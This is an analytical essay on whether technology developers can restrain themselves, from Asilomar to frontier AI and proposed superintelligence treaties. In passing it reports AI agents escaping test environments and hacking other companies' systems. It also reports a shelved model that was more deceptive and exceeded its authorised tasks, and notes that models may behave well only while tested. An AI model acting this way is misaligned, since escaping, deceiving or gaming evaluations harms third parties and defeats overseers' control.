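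By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other hosts. They admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

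In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the pause. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a quarrelsome meeting. When one working group proposed strict rules, a British specialist asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they probably had too little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such rules. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it.

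Under the agreement, most experiments could resume with precautions that matched their estimated risk, while the most dangerous would wait. The precautions included secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The day after the meeting, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of containment, P1 to P4. These applied only to researchers who took NIH money, so private companies could ignore them.

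### How Cambridge made the rules binding

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard, which wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a magazine-style cover story that one of his secretaries had noticed. He opened hearings on the evening that federal officials announced the NIH guidelines. The city council then halted the research for three months and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor.

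The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council passed an ordinance on 7 February, after a delay of seven months according to The Economist's *One city’s concern*. The ordinance banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for other recombinant DNA research in the city, and set up a committee to oversee the laboratories. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to his university that he could no longer do some research that the NIH allowed.

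### Who made the restraint work

Hurlbut (2025) notes in *Taking responsibility* that people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. The scientists saw a danger before anyone else did, stopped voluntarily and resumed under rules they had worked out together. In an essay for the Nobel Prize website, Berg writes that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

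That record is good evidence that the technology was safer than many people feared, but weak evidence that the moratorium helped, since unrestricted experiments might have done no harm either. It is more impressive that ambitious scientists gave up promising work because of a danger nobody had demonstrated. The pause lasted only about seven months, although the NIH did not substantially relax the rules that followed until the end of 1978.

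The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, consider the scientists' self-policing a small part of a much larger process. They point out that Ann Arbor, Berkeley, Princeton and several other cities held their own debates, and that none simply adopted the Asilomar recommendations. Cambridge required regular inspections, which the NIH had not. Public control did not drive the research away, and Cambridge became such a centre of biotechnology that people called it "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the long public debate with building trust.

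Scheffler's evidence partly supports them. When the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the battle over regulation there "has been fought", whereas neighbouring cities might still impose any kind of rule. But Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and some Californian companies avoided towns that seemed likely to regulate them. The Cambridge ordinance was also no longer in force, because the city had accidentally repealed it in 1978. This came to light only when Biogen enquired about moving there.

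Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines during that gap because they depended on federal grants. Both readings are therefore partly right. The scientists started the pause without outside pressure, but by the time they reached Asilomar they were impatient to end it. Grants and local laws kept the later rules in force, which goodwill alone might not have done.

### What Asilomar left out

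The organisers reached agreement partly by keeping the agenda narrow. When many of the participants met again 25 years later, they concluded that the original meeting had succeeded only because it dealt with safety alone, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). At the original meeting, participants did not formally discuss an open letter in which the activist group Science for the People demanded public participation.

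Military use was a more serious omission. Cobb (2025) describes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* how Baltimore told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", then ruled the subject out of the discussion. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out. By then the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA, which stricter laboratory rules for American biologists could not have stopped.

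The participants also said little about money. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Both inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the July letter. Berg knew about the application but kept quiet, because people might have concluded that the scientists wanted rules only so they could get back to work and profit from it. The patent eventually earned about $255 million, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Commercial pressure soon tested the new rules, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them while racing to clone the insulin gene, according to Yi.

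### The polygraph and the gene-edited babies

The polygraph spread without any comparable pause. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, tried his lie detector on a real theft in 1921, although nobody had shown that such a machine worked. The next year a judge refused to admit a polygraph result in the murder trial of James Frye. The case led to a rule that scientific evidence had to come from methods that scientists generally accept, and the polygraph failed this test.

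Employers could use the polygraph without a judge's permission. Aidinoff and Kaiser cite a 1983 report by a research office of the US Congress that found only limited evidence that the polygraph was valid. It also estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year. Experts doubted the polygraph both in court and in the workplace, but only judges had the power to act on those doubts. In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from using it.

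Most scientists agreed on a limit for gene editing, but one ignored it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. Chinese guidelines forbade the procedure but set no clear penalty, and several foreign scientists who knew something of his plans had not stopped him. A third edited child had been born by the time a court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such experiments a crime.

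### Mirror life

Biologists are trying to prevent the danger posed by mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet create. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and every known organism builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food outside the laboratory, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

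In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build mirror cells, set out this danger in the journal *Science*. They asked colleagues not to try to build such cells, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They expected building one to take at least another decade. Scientists repeated the call for a moratorium in February 2025 at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar, which WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* describes. A UNESCO bioethics committee also recommended a worldwide moratorium that year. In 2026 this restraint was still voluntary, and no treaty enforced it.

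So far, this restraint requires hardly anyone to give up a valuable product, because the scientists accept research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs. The restraint will be harder to maintain if that research makes a whole mirror cell cheap to build.

### Five conditions for restraint

These cases suggest five conditions that help people restrain their own technology.

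| Case | Few actors | Shared view of the danger | Little money at stake | Visible breaches | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Yes | Mostly | At first | Partly, since scientists publish their results | Grants, then local law |
| Polygraph, up to 1983 | No | No | No | Yes | Mainly in court |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | No | Mostly | Mostly | Only after the births | Too weak to deter |
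| Mirror life, 2026 | Yes, for now | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since it would take a large project | Little |

A norm is harder to maintain among many actors because a single violation can be enough to break it. Suppose 200 laboratories could do a forbidden experiment, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of refraining. The chance that all of them refrain is only 13 per cent. With five laboratories, it is 95 per cent, but it falls to 59 per cent if the prospect of profit lowers each one's chance of refraining to 90 per cent. Real competitors do not decide independently, because once one breaks the norm, the others have less reason to keep it.

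### Frontier developers' own policies

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published safety policies. These typically list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commit the company to testing for them and adding safeguards if a model has them. But the company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and can change the terms. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both changes reflect the risk that a company that stops alone could fall behind.

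AI meets the first of the five conditions fairly well, because only a few companies build the most capable models, though others are not far behind. It does badly on the next two. Amodei thinks there could be a one in four chance of catastrophe, while LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with the danger. The companies also stand to earn far more than Stanford did from its patent.

Outsiders can see a public release, but not what a company trains or uses internally. OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026, and outsiders learned of it because the agents attacked another company. When METR examined Anthropic, the company decided which evidence the public could read. Outside enforcement is only beginning, as some governments start to turn parts of these voluntary policies into law.

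The best evidence of restraint came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A policy written purely for show would not have required OpenAI to give up a launch in a fiercely competitive market. The delay may also have helped, since GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

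But this was a fairly easy decision for OpenAI, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so safety and profit favored the same choice. OpenAI also held back only a release and kept developing more capable models. It would be harder for a company to withhold a model that served its customers well but put everyone else at risk, or to halt training while competitors carried on. The biologists of 1974 did stop research, but only a few experiments for a few months, and these were not their main business.

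Some employees doubted that their own companies would pass such a test. That same September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Resignations do not prove that a company broke its policy, and people who stay may know just as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but considered current models low-risk.

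On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If many did, the companies would find it harder to claim that they were acting responsibly, but they would also lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision. In 1971 a scientist at another laboratory objected to Berg's experiment, which he had learned of because a student described it in class. AI developers keep their most advanced work secret from one another, so their own employees may be the only people able to raise a similar objection.

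## Ways to govern the development of superintelligence

An employee who objects to a dangerous project can at most slow down one company. Slowing down every company, or making them all more careful, requires governments. People have proposed four main approaches: banning superintelligence by treaty, setting binding national rules for developers, developing protective technology before dangerous technology, and developing AI quickly to stay ahead of rivals or bring the benefits sooner. Each has precedents in earlier technologies, but these are useful guides only to the extent that AI resembles those technologies.

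### How far the earlier cases carry over

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | No | No | Bomb-grade uranium or plutonium | No | Advanced chips, but finished models are easy to copy |
| Can outsiders see violations? | Yes, by testing petrol | Yes, by testing the air | Test explosions yes, secret plants less so | Rarely before publication | Large data centres yes, what they compute mostly no |
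| Developers | A few companies | A few companies | Governments | Universities, then companies | A few companies |
| Uses | One | Several | Mainly one | Medicine, farming, research | Nearly all intellectual work |
| Pace of change | Decades | Decades | Years | Years | Months |
| Can it act for itself? | No | No | No | Organisms can spread but cannot plan | Increasingly |

The phase-out of CFCs looks like the most encouraging precedent because only a few companies made them, as is the case with frontier models. But refrigerators work almost as well with other gases, whereas Aguirre's narrower AI tools would not do everything a superintelligence could. Inspectors also face a problem with AI that they did not face with leaded petrol, because a model that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends.

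*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) is fairly hopeful about governing AI. It argues that disruptive technologies from the printing press to the internet all eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. It concedes that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology and spreads faster, so treaties may be too slow. However, the historical record is a biased sample, because no one would be alive to study it if a technology had killed everyone.

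Most researchers who look for precedents turn to nuclear weapons. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that make this comparison and found that critics often consider the two technologies too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ.

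Nuclear history can supply concepts for governing AI. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower dared attack because the other could retaliate. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues have adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. One weakness of the newer idea is that nobody knows whether a cyberattack would stop an AI project, whereas everyone knew that a nuclear missile could destroy a city.

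Comparing AI with nuclear technology can also show what will not work. Many researchers have proposed an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Others answered that software has no equivalent of a kilogram of plutonium, which led some of them to the better idea of having inspectors count chips. The nuclear case also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy was once official American policy.

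Hatz is right that we can learn from differences, but they are more useful for ruling policies out than for showing which will succeed. Her review also left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in detail, so it probably includes little work by people who think the comparison is a waste of time.

### A treaty that forbids superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban is a draft treaty that four researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people go on using existing AI but stop developers from making it more capable. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

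- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. Further training of models that already exist has a lower limit, 10²³.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the legal maximum. The researchers chose low limits because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous system.

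To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every large group of chips into monitored buildings. Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, elsewhere. Running nonstop at their full standard 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so hardly anyone could secretly train a forbidden model on them. But they would reach 10²² in about a week, so the rule requiring approval above that level would rely partly on developers' honesty.

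Limits on computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less of it. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run within the legal limit would match one that would have needed 100 times as much computing power at the start. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Its drafters dislike this ban but think it necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

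The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. Members would deny chips to countries that did not join, much as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from outsiders. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally any action other members thought necessary to disrupt its project. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large groups of chips, and it would still face action if it tried to build superintelligence.

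The drafters expect governments to reach this point in stages. The United States and China would first make joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then set up secure lines of communication, share confidential information about their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Next they would test ways of checking each other's chips, and the limits would take effect only after that. The ban would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse, which could take decades.

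The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for a treaty on superintelligence, because it helped keep the number of nuclear powers far below what Kennedy feared. But a treaty on superintelligence would have to work far better, because one unaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas the world has survived nine nuclear powers.

Opponents fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters admit the danger but think the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This reply is fair as long as the monitoring stays limited to large data centres and a few thousand specialists. If methods improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor everyone's computers, which the drafters reject.

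A more serious problem is that nobody could force the United States or China to comply. Sanctions and sabotage might stop a small country, but these two have nuclear weapons. The vetoes are also a weakness. The drafters want them to stop anyone from loosening the limits, but they could also block the regular tightening needed as methods improved. The treaty's director-general could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol allows a two-thirds majority to tighten its limits for everyone.

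The draft treaty has also become less adequate since it was written. Its drafters say that governments must stop before AI can do much of the work of AI research, or they will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. A year later, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. A treaty signed in December 2026 would therefore probably need those extra controls, which the drafters call more invasive. The drafters also say that the political will for a treaty does not exist. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

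### Binding national rules

A country can pass laws without a rival's consent, and several national laws now apply to the largest developers. They mostly require a company to write down how it will manage serious risks, follow that plan and report accidents.

The European Commission has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026. It can test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

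| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must publish | A summary of their training data | Their safety framework | Their safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The Commission can test models | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

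Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York, which is about ten minutes of its turnover. The American laws therefore depend more on publicity, whistleblowers and the threat of lawsuits than on fines.

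The history of leaded petrol is the best argument for laws that give agencies the power to restrict dangerous technology. The United States limited leaded petrol on health grounds only after an agency had the legal power to do so. The rules for genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that local law does not have to drive an industry away.

But these laws mostly control what companies publish and sell, and an intelligence explosion would start inside a company, with AI systems that no customer has used. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would show how far the EU's powers extend. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests, which would leave the most dangerous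 stage of development less well regulated than the finished product.

The laws also leave much of the burden of proof on the public. Hatz describes proposals to borrow a principle from nuclear safety, under which a developer must show that its work keeps certain risks below a fixed limit. By contrast, under an AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ethyl had demanded a similar standard for leaded petrol. Requiring developers to prove safety would protect the public better, but it would amount to a ban on very capable models as long as nobody knows how to prove that they are safe. A country that imposed this requirement alone would hold back only its own developers.

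### Protective technology first

Bostrom has long argued that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. He calls this differential technological development. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar case, urging technologists to develop tools that favour defence faster, such as vaccines and secure software.

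A head start on defense can matter a great deal. Suppose engineers can repair half of a country's remaining vulnerable computer systems each year. If they start three years before criminals get a new hacking tool, only an eighth of the systems will still be vulnerable when the tool appears, compared with all of them if they start that day. Anthropic's proofs for 123 software libraries are an example of such preparation, as are better air filters in public buildings, stocks of protective masks and power stations that can run without the internet. These general defenses also help against dangers that nobody has predicted.

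After the Asilomar meeting, scientists postponed some experiments until they had safer bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed a nutrient it could not get in the human gut. Researchers could then do experiments that would have been riskier with ordinary bacteria. The nuclear powers likewise fitted locks and safer switches to their weapons without waiting for a treaty.

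The case against relying on protective technology is that attackers may have a lasting advantage. The MIRI researchers give biological weapons as a possible example, since spreading a disease could be much cheaper than protecting everyone from it. They also expect a superintelligence to invent new kinds of weapons that nobody could prepare for. Protective technology is therefore a good defense against criminals who use AI but a poor one against a superintelligence that wants to get rid of people.

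Safety work can increase the danger. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The AI that builds defences is also mostly the same general-purpose AI that could attack them, so it is hard to control whether defensive or offensive capabilities arrive first.

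Even so, anyone can start on this approach without permission, which is an advantage over the other three. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. In late 2026 companies and governments were doing some of this work, but no major government had delayed AI development to allow time for it.

### Continuing quickly

Some people want to continue developing superintelligence quickly so that more of the people now alive can enjoy its benefits. Others want to stay ahead of a rival they trust less. They argue that a country with a clear lead can set the terms of any agreement, defend itself against hostile AI, and use some of its lead time to work on safety.

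The American government takes this view. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies can rent. The best Nvidia chip China could buy was the second-tier H200, which required a licence. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and guessed that China was many years behind.

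The wartime atomic bomb is the usual precedent. American scientists raced to build it because they feared that Germany would get it first, and a nuclear monopoly for Hitler would have been a disaster. In late 1944 it became clear that Germany was far behind, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. The American monopoly lasted four years and did not lead to an agreement on controlling nuclear weapons. For people who care more about the benefits of technology, nuclear power and golden rice are better precedents, because delaying them probably led to many deaths.

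A lead improves safety only if it is long enough and the leader is willing to use it to slow down. The MIRI researchers estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is less than half of the 1.3 years that Bostrom recommends in his main example. Stafford and colleagues find that races are especially dangerous when the competitors are close together, because either could lose by slowing down.

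Critics also dispute the belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. Alvin Wang Graylin calls it "complete BS" on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious but also see little sign that China is racing. Chinese companies are, however, interested in AI that improves AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that these companies expect AGI but do not yet take superintelligence as seriously. If he is right, an American sprint toward superintelligence could persuade them to take it more seriously.

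People who profit from a race are poor judges of whether it is necessary. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) advises taking Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not using them as cover for entrenching American developers or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. AI development was still rapid in December 2026, since neither the United States nor China had agreed to slow down and existing laws did not require it.

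### Whether the United States and China could agree

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to begin talks between their governments, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The talks took place in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of limits on AI. Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026).

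Two days later the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up as a possible way to keep disputes from escalating.

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative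 Chinese outlet.

The essay is good evidence that people can now discuss the danger openly at a high level in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. But the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, which also discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and poor countries' lack of computing power. The essay does not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

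The essay's proposals are modest. It says that AI is unlike any existing technology, so countries have no mature experience of governance to copy, and that they should not impose a single model of regulation on one another. Since a full agreement is unlikely soon, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. The essay, which appeared the day Washington announced its new chip restrictions, also blames one-sided export controls for destroying the trust that countries would need to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together.

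Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. Afterwards Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions, although China's short record of the meeting added little detail. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

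The incident channel and the promise about military decisions resemble the first two stages of MIRI's plan, though neither government has endorsed the plan's goal. These were also the easiest steps. Neither country wants a computer to start a war by mistake, so neither gave up anything it valued, and nobody outside an army can easily check whether a person really made a military decision. A limit on training would be much harder because each country would have to give up something it wants and let the other inspect its data centres.

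The American lead over China is another obstacle to a halt on AI development. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came only when each superpower could destroy the other. A halt today would leave the United States with better models and more chips, so China might see it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Americans could object that they would be giving up their lead. In the near future, the two countries could plausibly agree to warn each other of accidents and to keep dangerous models away from criminals. A halt would probably require a serious accident, or evidence that convinced both governments that neither could control what it was building.

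### Where people who disagree could support the same measures

People's views about whether superintelligence would be good explain much of their disagreement about policy.

| View | Approach it favours |
|---|---|
| With present methods, superintelligence would probably kill everyone | A treaty, enforced against every country |
| Future generations count, and even a moderate risk of extinction is worth a long wait | A treaty, or a long delay by other means |
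| Only people alive today count, and the benefits would be immense | Rapid development, with a short pause near the end |
| The main danger is that a few people gain control | National rules and independent checks on both companies and governments |
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely, or its effects will arrive slowly | Ordinary regulation and resilience |
| Nobody may impose such a risk without consent | No launch until the public agrees, whatever the experts say |

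People who share a goal can favor different policies because they disagree about the facts. Someone who fears extinction might still want the United States to race if she is sure China will not stop and would be less careful. A treaty might appeal even to someone who expects great benefits, if he thinks alignment needs thirty more years.

People who disagree about superintelligence can support the same measure for different reasons. Bostrom wants a brief pause when AGI is ready, but a leader could pause without being overtaken only if its rivals paused too or were far behind. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that could last for decades. Both plans would be easier to carry out if governments could check from outside whether a data centre was training a new model, so both sides have reason to fund research on how to do this. Someone who wants to keep racing might also support the research,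 because the same technology would reveal what a rival is doing.

Better protection against theft has equally wide appeal. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and a thief who copied it could skip the expensive part of building it. Such a theft would end the United States' lead, give criminals a powerful system and undermine any treaty. The MIRI researchers recommend stronger security for AI projects, which people who want America to win the race should also support.

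Prompt reports of accidents are useful on almost any view. They help developers fix the remaining faults if superintelligence is nearly safe, and provide evidence that might persuade governments to stop development if it is not. According to the *Qiushi* essay, countries have no common rules for reporting software flaws. 青原 writes that several flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, partly because differing rules delayed a response. A shared standard would fit the channel that Trump and Xi have already agreed to set up.

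Chip controls show how such an agreement can break down. People who want a treaty and people who want to win the race both want to limit who has advanced chips. But the treaty would offer China chips if it joined, whereas current American policy denies it the best ones whatever it does. The essay names such controls as a reason for distrust. A register of where large groups of chips are would be easier for both countries to accept, since a register alone would not take chips away from anyone. It would still worry people who fear a permanent halt, because governments that know where all the chips are can switch them off. A fixed expiry date would reassure some of them, since the register would end unless governments agreed to renew it.
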